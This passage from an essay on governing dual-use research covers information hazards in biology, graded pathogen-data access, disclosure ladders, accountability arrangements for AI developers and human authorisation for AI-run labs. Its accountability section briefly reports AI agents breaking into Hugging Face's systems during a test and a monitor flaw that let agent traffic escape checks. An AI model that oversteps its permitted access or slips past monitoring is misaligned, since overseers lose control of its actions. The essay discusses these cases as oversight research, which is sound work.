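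The journals withheld the methods for several months, which delayed flu researchers, and then published them despite objections that the details were too dangerous to print. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in September 2011, before the board gave its advice, so redaction could have dealt with the data hazard but came too late to prevent the idea hazard. The dispute also made the two papers far more famous than they would otherwise have been.

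By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, the case for withholding the methods was fairly good. An attacker would have needed skill to use them, but no quick remedy existed if an attack succeeded. The case for informing health authorities was also good, because some hoped to watch for the same mutations in nature. Managed access could have served both purposes. Without it, the board had to choose between withholding useful information from people entitled to it and releasing it to everyone.

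### A flaw in DNA screening

By 2025 one group of researchers had built the kind of system that the board lacked. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce versions of dangerous proteins that this software missed. Before publishing, the team told the people responsible for the software in confidence and worked with them on repairs, which closed much of the gap but not all of it.

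Anyone can read the paper, but its authors withheld sensitive data and code, which they divided into tiers by hazard. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds this material and vets scientists who request it. The authors designed the arrangement with that organisation, and the journal accepted it.

The main drawback is that sceptical scientists have to apply for permission before they can check the work in full. Applicants from little-known institutions may find it harder to prove that they are trustworthy. Microsoft gave the organisation an endowment to run the system. This secures the archive for the long term, but Microsoft also employs the lead author, so it is funding the body that decides who may examine his results. A foundation or government with no stake in the paper would be a better funder.

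This went better than the H5N1 dispute partly because the flaw was in software. A small number of developers could repair it, so the authors had someone to warn and something useful to tell them. A team that discovers how to make a virus more transmissible has no equivalent group to warn. The lesson that does carry over is to have a custodian for the sensitive material before the paper appears, as these authors did.

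### Graded access to pathogen data

Both of these cases concerned results that already existed. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (February 2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose deciding who may use certain data before anyone collects them. Their proposal covers only new data, and they stress that the great majority of biological data should stay open.

The proposal focuses on data because withholding them can limit what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). The model did badly at predicting the effects of changes to human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal later trained it further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, and it improved, including at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity.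 The experiment suggests that such data give a model relevant abilities, and that leaving them out achieves little if a later user can add them back.

Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
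| 0 | Everything not covered below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and evasion of tests, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users only |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
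| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, virulent or able to evade immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest controls |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data and take away only results that somebody had checked. Health researchers in England and the United States already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models. Scientists who trained a model on the most hazardous data would not be allowed to remove the raw weights.

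Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. These would bind companies as well as government grantees. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The government would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing is most valuable.

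The proposal has not been put into practice, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge what might go wrong. The US National Institutes of Health already uses committees to control access to human genetic data, and scientists have waited months for decisions that some considered arbitrary and could hardly challenge. Trusted research environments are also expensive, so small laboratories would need public support.

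A more basic worry is that the levels may protect the wrong data. They are based on the assumption that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, such as how tightly a protein binds to human cells, and can learn much less from genetic sequences alone. The proposal acknowledges that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If that approach keeps improving, developers could give models dangerous abilities using the vast number of sequences already public, which the proposal does not restrict. The proposal calls for experiments to settle the question, and it would be wise to run them before building the whole system. The case for starting with new data is that nobody can recall what is already online, and detailed measurements of dangerous viruses are still costly to produce. The plan would also need the agreement of other countries with large biology laboratories, because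 data published openly in one country can be downloaded in others.

### A ladder of disclosure

Restrictions of this sort create an opportunity for abuse. A company could label an embarrassing result an information hazard, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a procedure in July 2026 to prevent this in research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave compatibly with human values. Research teams would publish as much as they safely could, on one of four levels:

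- **Level 0:** the team makes code, data and results public, as far as the law allows.
- **Level 1:** the team publishes but redacts dangerous parts, such as weights or details of an attack, and records why.
- **Level 2:** the team shares sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, who try to repeat the work or find faults in it.
- **Level 3:** the team announces that the material exists and why it is holding it back, and releases it once the risk has fallen or safeguards exist.

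No level allows a team to hide that it is withholding material. Navaie proposes separating evidence about a system from the capability itself. Drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects, but not how they synthesise a drug. An AI company could likewise show how it tested a model without releasing the weights.

A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study, and at least one outside expert. Its members would have to sign a justification with five parts: who could misuse the material and how; how likely and serious the harm would be; whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it; which level applies; and a date or condition for reconsidering. A missing part would be a reason to refuse the restriction.

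A public log would then record the level of restriction, the kinds of material withheld, the date the restriction is due to end and the names of the committee members. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have had no part in the original decision. A standing body with recorded minutes would take over for claims that a company uses to justify deploying a model.

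Navaie starts from the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, which include the open sharing of findings and organised scepticism. The ladder limits some of the sharing and is meant to preserve the scepticism by assigning it to vetted people. This is a reasonable compromise, and it improves on current practice in at least one respect, because a company will find it harder to keep a result hidden indefinitely if it has to name the people who approved the secrecy and set a date for reviewing it.

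The bargain is weaker for people who are not vetted. An unvetted critic may object that the danger described in the justification does not support the restriction, but the public log only has to give the basic rationale. She would have to challenge the full argument without seeing it and rely on the second committee to read it. Committees could reduce this problem by publishing a short version of the justification that describes the type of attacker and the scale of harm but omits the method.

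The lead researcher's seat on the committee is another weakness. She knows the material best, but she may want to hide a flaw in her work or, like many academics, to publish regardless of the danger. It would be better if she gave evidence but did not vote. Companies can also use their own safety staff in place of the outside domain expert for less consequential claims that involve proprietary knowledge. How much of a company's confidential material outside evaluators should see is a wider question of accountability.

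The log could also create an attention hazard. Attackers who read that a team had withheld "prompts that defeat the safeguards of a current model" would learn that such prompts existed. Entries that used broad categories would reveal less, but they would make the restriction harder to judge. For most alignment research, the risk of alerting attackers seems acceptable, since they already assume that AI models have weaknesses.

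On the date set for reconsideration, the committee must review the restriction but may renew it. The option to renew is right for model weights, because nobody can recall them after release. But a committee that justifies the restriction with the same sentence every year has stopped reviewing it, so each renewal should require a fresh justification.

Nobody has yet tried the procedure. The ladder is part of a wider code of research practice, and Navaie tested only a scoring system for that code, on eight papers. A second person scored three of them and mostly agreed. In a separate pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person are weak evidence, but if scientists rarely check published work, few will volunteer to apply for access and check restricted work. Navaie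 suggests that funders reserve 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets to pay for such checks. Without that money, people with Level 2 access could easily have no reason to examine the evidence.

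## Accountability: who must answer, to whom and for what

Navaie's ladder of disclosure would let vetted outsiders see sensitive evidence, but an outsider who finds a fault in it also needs someone who has to respond. Accountability provides this, but people use the word very loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning.

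### A definition to use as a checklist

For Bovens, accountability is a relationship between an actor, such as a laboratory, and a forum, the person or body that the actor answers to. It has seven elements:

1. there is an actor and a forum;
2. the actor has an obligation to come forward;
3. the actor must explain and justify something;
4. what it explains is its own conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
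6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

Bovens's definition, which he developed with the institutions of the European Union in mind, also suits research. For example, a virologist might be allowed to work with a dangerous flu strain as long as her staff are vaccinated. She is accountable for the vaccinations if she must report every year to a committee that can question her, find that she broke the condition and close her laboratory, but not if she only posts a safety statement on her website.

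The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, so a voluntary audit may count. Consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum. An ombudsman usually cannot force an agency to change, but can give parliament a reason to do so. If no consequence is possible, Bovens thinks the actor is only providing information.

Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, because the actor answers for what it has already done. A committee that approves an experiment beforehand is exercising control rather than holding anyone to account. A forum can still examine skipped tests and near misses long before a disaster, which matters when the harm is a pandemic, since a verdict afterwards would come far too late. Bovens points out that actors who expect a bad verdict often change their behaviour in advance.

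Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency, moral responsibility and legal liability. Transparency gives the public information, but it doesn't require anyone in particular to examine that information or the developer to reply to those who do. Moral responsibility concerns whether somebody deserves praise or blame, whether or not they must answer to anyone. A developer who secretly skips a safety test is responsible for that even if nobody asks, while the head of a laboratory may have to answer for a technician's mistake without being to blame for it. Legal liability is one consequence that an actor held to account may face. It is a duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, which courts usually impose after somebody has suffered harm.

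### Why developers are hard to hold to account

In a large organisation, many people contribute to each result, and outsiders cannot easily tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Different people choose an AI model's training data, design the training, test the model and decide to release it. Some of them will have left the company before anyone misuses the model.

A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each person for his or her own contribution. Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest, and medical tribunals use it, but it requires the forum to establish what each person did. Holding every member to account would treat a junior data analyst like the executive who ordered the release. For research of concern, it seems best to start with the organisation, because a forum can then demand an explanation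 without first establishing who was at fault. A named executive should also answer, since a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense.

Developers also judge their own work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the company's safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons met the required standard. Anthropic had written the standard, built the safeguards and assessed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025, the same month, until April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where people gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the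 lapse in its August 2026 risk report, but the public had to rely on the company both to find the problem and to report it.

Confidentiality can leave a forum without the information it needs. Anthropic published a redacted version of its safeguards report and explained that the internal version had more detail on proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. Only the second of these is an information hazard. Withholding proprietary details mainly protects the company's business, and withholding preliminary analyses saves it from defending unfinished work. Both interests are legitimate, but the public has to take the company's word for which of the three reasons justifies a particular omission.

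Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because an assessor's findings can end up in court. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mentions a US court that ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that expects the same will be tempted to show the assessor less.

Even a well-informed forum needs a standard to judge by. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have not agreed on what those methods are. When a developer describes a catastrophic risk as "low", an assessor can check the evidence but may have no agreed threshold to compare it with.

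### What the main arrangements offer

Companies, governments and scholars have tried or proposed several ways around these obstacles. Each provides a forum, but they differ in why the developer has to answer to it, what it can examine, and what happens if the verdict goes against the developer.

| Arrangement | Why the developer answers | What the forum can examine | What a bad verdict can lead to |
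|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors inside the company | Its own promise | Live systems, staff and records, if the terms allow | Bad publicity, or pressure from the board |
| Outside review of a risk report | Its own policy | The full report and the evidence behind it | Bad publicity, or a revised report |
| White House accord | A signature with no legal force | Whatever the auditor's contract covers | Embarrassment |
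| Illinois audits | State law | Compliance with the law's requirements | Whatever the state decides to do |
| Mandatory insurance | Law, if a government adopts it | Anything that affects the insurer's losses | A higher premium or no cover |

### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. Other dangerous industries have long had similar arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

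METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence). Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw METR found, in which changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the monitoring system was much less likely to check it. METR thought this would be hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider testing only the finished model would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another bug within a day of hearing about it.

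METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, instead of the planned two, investigating why the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement, so a forum working under those terms cannot be sure of being able to tell the public what it learned.

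The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors. How much this achieves will depend on the terms, and Charnock and colleagues set out the main choices.

The paper recommends that assessors see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and that the company give a specific reason for refusing any further request. Interviews matter because staff may know about weaknesses that nobody has written down, although some may say less in front of an assessor. The paper favours a permanent presence over occasional visits because systems change soon after a visit, and a company that controls the timing may invite assessors when it expects a good result.

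After an assessment, the public could be told nothing, told only that it took place, or given a summary of the findings or a detailed report with the evidence. Saying only that an assessment took place could mislead, because readers might take the company's participation as a sign that its practices were adequate. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter. They would let the developer correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The assessor would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

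An exit clause would let a developer stop publication altogether. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also let them avoid bad publicity, the main consequence they face under a voluntary arrangement. Readers would then see mostly favourable reports and could mistake them for a fair sample.

An assessor who finds a serious problem also needs someone to report it to. Charnock and colleagues would start with a senior employee responsible for safety, then go to the board or another oversight body if the response was inadequate. They also want a route to government, but accept that this may be hard to establish while companies can decline to take part. For now, then, a developer can end the arrangement, and nobody outside the company can order it to repair a dangerous flaw.

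Assessors can lose their independence too. Someone who works in a developer's office for a year may befriend the staff or hope for a job there. Under US law, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work with a bank they examined, and a similar rule could apply to assessors. Rotating assessors would also help, but few organisations can do this work, and each new assessor would have to learn the developer's systems.

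A company that volunteers for oversight takes on legal and reputational risks that its competitors avoid by declining. Making oversight mandatory for all developers would remove this disadvantage. Anthropic, itself a developer, proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that governments require developers to engage external evaluators, disclose risks and incidents, and be accountable to the government.

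### Outside review of a risk report

Letting outsiders read a company's full risk report is simpler. In 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on chemical and biological risks. Such a review handles confidentiality well, because the public can learn the reviewers' verdict without seeing details that would help someone make a weapon.

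Such reviewers are willing to disagree with the company that invited them. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on additional non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. The reviewers were judging the quality of the argument, so the risk may still have been very low. But a developer that claims a risk is very low should be able to show it, and a forum that can publicly reject its argument gives it a reason to try harder.

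Reviewers of a company's report mostly see what the company knows about itself. If nobody at Anthropic had noticed that the filters were off on its feedback platforms, no document would have mentioned the lapse, and SecureBio could not have questioned it. An embedded assessor who tested the filters on live traffic might have found it. The obligation is also weak because it depends on a policy that Anthropic wrote and has revised several times.

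### A voluntary accord and a legal audit

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

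By Bovens's standard, a moral obligation can be enough if the companies really feel bound by it. Anthropic's commitment to pause was also public and self-imposed, and the company abandoned it, which is a reason for doubt. The accord's other weakness is its forum. An auditor can question a company and judge its controls, but the verdict may go only to the company's own directors, who share its interest in releasing its products. They may still act on the verdict, since they do not want a disaster either, but the public, which would bear most of the harm, would then have no way to know whether they did.

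From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. A developer could not legally skip the audit in a bad year, as it could under a voluntary arrangement.

The law is weaker on judgement. According to Charnock and colleagues, the auditor checks compliance with the part of the law that requires each developer to publish its own safety framework, including its approach to third-party assessment of catastrophic risks. A company that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it could presumably pass. The developer also chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The auditor can only report a failure, so, as with an ombudsman, the consequences depend on whether the state acts. University groups that release biological AI models are unlikely to count as large frontier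 developers, so the requirement would presumably not apply to them.

California's SB 53 could fill part of the gap. It requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. This gives a public body regular information about the risks themselves, but the information comes from the developers, so the office would need its own experts to question it.

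### Can insurance make researchers answer?

None of these arrangements makes a laboratory pay for the danger it imposes on other people. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie suggested converting a project's risk into a price and adding it to the project's cost. A funder would then decide as usual whether the science was worth its full cost to society. The price could come from an official risk assessment or from a requirement that researchers buy liability insurance.

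Compulsory insurance makes the insurer a forum to which a laboratory must answer. The insurer can inspect the laboratory, ask about past accidents, and raise the premium or refuse cover, without which the laboratory could not begin work. These consequences come before any harm, which is an advantage over lawsuits. Because its own money is at stake, the insurer also has reason to distrust generous assumptions an applicant might make about its precautions. But the public receives no explanation. The insurer answers to its shareholders and asks about the losses it would have to cover, which may be far smaller than the harm.

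Estimates of the risk from bird flu research show how widely a fair insurance premium could vary. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figures were a 1 in 10,000 chance per laboratory-year of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people. If a court valued each life at $1 million (an invented figure), damages would come to $20 trillion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the fair premium would be $2 billion a year, which few laboratories could pay. On Fouchier's estimate of the chance, less than 3 in 100 billion, the fair premium for the same pandemic would be below $600. Insurance would therefore not settle the disagreement about probability, but somebody would lose money by being wrong.

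No insurer could pay $20 trillion. If the largest available policy pays $10 billion and the annual chance of such a loss is 1 in 10,000, the insurer's expected payout is $1 million a year, so the premium reflects only 1/2,000 of the expected harm. Once 10,000 deaths have exhausted the policy, further deaths cost the insurer nothing, and it has no financial reason to reward a precaution that would reduce the toll from 100 million to 20 million. The laboratory's incentives are no better, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

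Insurance could still work for smaller accidents, and the precautions that prevent those often make large ones less likely too, since a worker who never becomes infected can't start a pandemic. For catastrophic losses, the official assessment that Farquhar and his colleagues offer as an alternative seems better. A public body could charge a project for its whole expected harm, including harm that nobody could compensate. The charge would discourage dangerous work even if there wasn't enough money to pay the victims. But the officials setting the charge wouldn't be risking their own money, so they too would need to explain their estimate to someone who could reject it.

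Misuse is harder to insure than accidents. After an attack, a court would have to trace the weapon to a particular paper or model and decide how much the attacker's own choice reduced the developer's liability. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk beforehand. Jackson and colleagues explain that risk assessments for nuclear plants assume engineers can largely identify in advance how a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that people use for many different tasks. Insurers might therefore exclude catastrophic misuse from the policy, leaving the public unprotected even though the developer is insured.

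### When an AI system runs the research

So far the actor has been a person or organisation that decided to do the research, but AI systems now make some of those decisions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes several degrees of independence. An assistant searches the literature or writes code under close human direction. An agentic system plans and carries out research on a computer. A self-driving laboratory selects, performs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. What King calls an AI Scientist also forms and revises hypotheses. An early example was Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. It chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory equipment and used the results to reassess the hypotheses.

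Yeast is harmless, but a system of this type could work with pathogens, and then nobody may have chosen the experiment that goes wrong. The system itself cannot be held accountable, because even if it can explain what it did, a fine or a ruined career means nothing to it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientific publishers increasingly refuse to list AI tools as authors, because responsibility for a publication stays with humans. This does not settle which human is accountable. The candidates include the scientist who set the goal, the company that trained the model and the owner of a laboratory that customers operate over the internet.

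The institution that runs the system should answer first. It may not have foreseen the particular experiment, but it decided to give the system access to equipment and materials, and a forum can ask whether that decision was reasonable. The institution can be held accountable without proof that anyone wanted the result. If such proof were required, an institution could reduce its accountability by giving its systems more freedom.

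Jimenez and colleagues also suggest, as a starting point, requiring explicit, recorded human authorisation for any physical experiment an AI system initiates, any irreversible intervention and any release of an agent that can modify itself. Companies that rent out automated laboratories and institutional review boards would adopt this as a minimum. Because agents have already acted outside their intended limits, the proposal does not rely on written instructions telling them to be careful. With a record made at the time, a forum would know whom to question and could check their answers.

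The requirement could easily become a formality. If a laboratory proposes 500 experiments in an eight-hour day, one person has less than a minute to consider each. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out an effective authorisation system for a working laboratory, and that fluent AI systems may weaken people's critical thinking. A tired scientist who approves everything adds little safety and would mainly be a convenient person to blame after an accident.

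Reserving individual approval for hazardous or irreversible steps would be more practical. Routine experiments could go ahead within limits a person had set beforehand, such as a list of permitted organisms and procedures. The AI system should not decide which steps count as hazardous, because any hazardous step it mistook for a safe one would go ahead without human approval. Separate software that the system cannot alter could block anything outside the limits until a person had reviewed it.

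Along with a name and a time, the log would need to show a forum what the system proposed, what information it gave the person about the danger, how long she had to decide, and whether she had the expertise and authority to refuse. If she approved a dangerous experiment because the system had described it as routine, the forum could see from the log that she acted on false information and ask the institution why it had given her no other way to check.

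## Justice, public consent and freedom of inquiry

A scientist asked to authorise an AI system's experiment can refuse, but the people an escaped pathogen might kill usually never learn that the experiment is taking place. Ordinary research ethics does little for them because its rules mainly protect participants, such as people joining a drug trial, who must first be told the risks and may decline. According to *Integrating evolutionary aspects into dual-use discussion*, the legacy of the Nuremberg Code and the later Declaration of Helsinki kept debate focused for decades on research with humans and other animals. A team that works only with viruses or computer models has no participants, so it needs nobody's consent, even if its work could endanger more people than any drug trial.

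In *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, distinguishes between laboratory staff, people who live nearby and the wider public. Staff can consent to the risks of their work, whereas the other two groups have made no such choice. A firefighter can fairly face more danger than a librarian because he chose the job knowing the risks, and a technician can make the same choice if her employer is honest about what she will handle. Resnik warns that such consent may be worth little if a company moves dangerous work to a country that protects workers badly.

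### Extending the Nuremberg Code to bystanders

In April 1947, during the Nazi doctors' trial, a physician working with the prosecution drafted six requirements for legitimate research. The judges expanded them to ten in their verdict that August, and these became the Nuremberg Code. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes that the Code addressed research in general, not only the defendants' actions. The Code's first requirement is the subject's voluntary consent. Lipsitch and Galvani based their proposed test on two others. Under that test, the benefits of research must outweigh the risk and be unobtainable by safer means.

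*The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson, 2015) argues that the requirements about benefits should also apply to research that threatens public health, even if it has no human subjects. People have largely treated accidental infections as a workplace safety problem. That makes sense when only the staff are in danger, but much less sense for experiments that create virulent, transmissible strains of flu.

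It would be strange to protect a volunteer from needless risk but not a bystander who never agreed to it. A critic could reply that the Code protects people whom researchers use, and that the risk to bystanders is only a side effect. Driving also puts bystanders at risk, the critic could add, and nobody makes drivers prove that they couldn't have taken the train. But Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson limit their claim to a small class of research. Drivers also impose roughly similar risks on one another, whereas most people exposed to an escaped virus don't run a laboratory.

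Consent cannot be required from everyone the research puts at risk, since one refusal among eight billion people would stop the work. Bystanders therefore cannot refuse as a participant can, which is a good reason to apply the other requirements strictly. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticised a US funding principle on replacing dangerous experiments for overlooking that different experiments can promote the same values. For example, there may be no safer way to learn which mutations let a particular virus spread through the air, but if the purpose is to save lives in a pandemic, work on a vaccine against many strains might serve it as well. On this view, the vaccine work could count as an alternative even though it answers a different scientific question.

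### Hypothetical consent

If nobody can ask the public about a risk, a reviewer might work out what people would have said. On this approach, the risk is acceptable if everyone exposed to it would have agreed to it under fair conditions, for instance without knowing whether they would benefit.

The invented project described earlier would save 10,000 lives but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 50 million. In a world of eight billion people, each person has a 1 in 1.6 million chance of dying because of the project and a 1 in 800,000 chance of being saved by it. Someone who knew only these figures would have a reason to agree to it.

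The main objection is that an agreement nobody made does not bind anyone, a point the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made against hypothetical contracts in general. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without asking, even if the patient would have said yes. Likewise, the calculation gives a reason to think the project worthwhile, but it does not show that anyone gave permission.

It is still useful as a test of fairness. If only the 1.2 billion people in rich countries could obtain the resulting vaccine, everyone else would still have a 1 in 1.6 million chance of dying but no chance of being saved. They would have no reason to agree, even though the expected totals would not change.

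### Compensation

A funder could also pay people for the risk. If a life is worth $1 million (the invented figure from the insurance example), compensation for a 1 in 1.6 million chance of death would be about 63 cents. Paying everyone in the world would cost $5 billion. The funder could instead spend that money on something that protects everyone, such as vaccine stockpiles.

But paying someone is not the same as getting their permission. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking, and leaves its full price on the doorstep, has still taken it without permission. The philosopher Robert Nozick added that people fear some harms even when they expect full compensation, so they would live in fear if society let anyone impose such harms and pay afterwards. For catastrophic harm, compensating the victims afterwards is also impossible because they would be dead.

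Paying beforehand avoids that problem, but people with little money will usually accept less for the same risk. If laboratories paid whatever each community asked, dangerous work would tend to move to the poorest places. A fixed payment per person, regardless of income, would remove the incentive to move there.

### Democratic authorisation

Resnik looks to the "consent" of the governed in a democracy, where citizens accept risks through laws and elected representatives. Unlike hypothetical consent, this consent involves decisions that real people make and can later reverse.

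Democratic control of research is often weak in practice. US biosafety committees must have at least two members from outside the institution to represent the local community. Resnik thinks this is not nearly enough, because others have already decided whether to fund such work by the time a study reaches the committee. He also acknowledges that companies and wealthy individuals can influence officials through lobbying and donations, and recommends public meetings and debates as a partial remedy.

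Two of his examples had different results. In the Florida Keys, officials polled residents and held meetings about releasing genetically modified mosquitoes to reduce a species that carries dengue. County voters approved a trial in 2016, but voters in Key Haven, the proposed site, did not, and the organisers moved it. In Manhattan, Kansas, many residents opposed a $1.25 billion laboratory of the highest safety level because an accident could devastate livestock, while state politicians wanted the 400 jobs. The laboratory opened in 2023, and it is unclear whether the public meetings did more than delay it.

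The most serious objection to democratic authorisation is that many of the people at risk cannot vote on the research. Key Haven could largely protect itself by refusing the mosquitoes, because they don't travel far. An escaped flu virus would reach people in countries that had no say, so a town that accepts a flu laboratory for the jobs also accepts a risk on behalf of everyone else. When a developer posts a model's weights online, there is no local community to consult. An international body could represent more of those at risk, though some of its member governments would not represent their own citizens.

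Secrecy is a smaller problem. Voters cannot judge details that are too dangerous to publish, but Resnik thinks institutions can usually disclose the type of study they propose without revealing anything sensitive.

Democratic authorisation seems to be the best of these substitutes where it applies, but it doesn't cover people in other countries. A government could at least apply the fairness test to them and refuse projects that would expose them to danger without offering them any benefit.

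### Who gets the benefits

People outside the country where research is done often do get a poor deal from it. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) network because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under a framework that WHO members adopted in 2011, manufacturers that receive such samples promise vaccines or other help in return. A funder of research of concern could ask for something similar, for example that any resulting vaccine be affordable in poorer countries.

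Fairness also counts against some safety measures. According to the Global Health Security Index, cited in World Economic Forum (2025), 94 percent of countries lack systems to govern dual-use biological risks. If access to a sensitive model required such national oversight, a careful virologist in almost any poorer country would lose access because of her government's failings. Resnik argues that access to dangerous materials should depend on the security risk a person poses, not on ethnicity or politics, although he admits that relevant factors can be hard to tell from irrelevant ones.

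The virologist would lose something she has now. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The survey assessed 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5 percent of those judged potentially dangerous were fully open source. Openness on this scale is a security problem, but it also lets scientists without much money do advanced work.

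Funding rules can exclude people too. Chan and colleagues report that a US executive order of May 2025 ended federal support for certain gain-of-function research by foreign entities, but only suspended other dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written new rules. Treating foreign laboratories differently is reasonable because US officials cannot easily inspect them. But a rule based on location treats a well-run laboratory abroad like a careless one. It may also increase the danger if scientists continue the work with less money. Resnik points out that countries unable to afford high-security laboratories may do risky research in less secure ones. Paying for safe laboratories abroad would be fairer and would also protect Americans.

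In the 2026 Asilomar principles, Berke and colleagues want the benefits of AI to reach all of humanity "without deepening security or development divides". They also want governments that limit dangerous capabilities to try to reduce the incentives for acquiring them. This is sensible, because a government that expects to receive vaccines in the next pandemic has less reason to start its own programme on dangerous viruses. But the principle does not make anyone responsible for supplying the vaccines, and reducing a country's incentive to seek dangerous capabilities does not give its scientists the access they need for ordinary research.

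The proposal for graded access to pathogen data is more practical, at least for small US laboratories. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure computing platform that such laboratories could use, with fees supporting its later operation. They also argue that controlling the most hazardous data would make it safer to release AI models openly, which would help scientists everywhere. However, the proposal makes no specific provision for researchers in poorer countries. A scientist in Kinshasa could supply samples from an outbreak and later have to pay a foreign platform to analyse the resulting dataset. Free places for such researchers, or platforms in their own regions, would cost little compared with the rest of the system.

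### Freedom of inquiry

Scientists also oppose restrictions because they believe they should be free to choose what to study and publish. Some defend this freedom as a right. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, commits states to respect the freedom that scientific research requires, and Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of research. On this view, inquiry is part of freedom of thought and expression, so a government needs a strong reason to interfere even if the research turns out to be useless.

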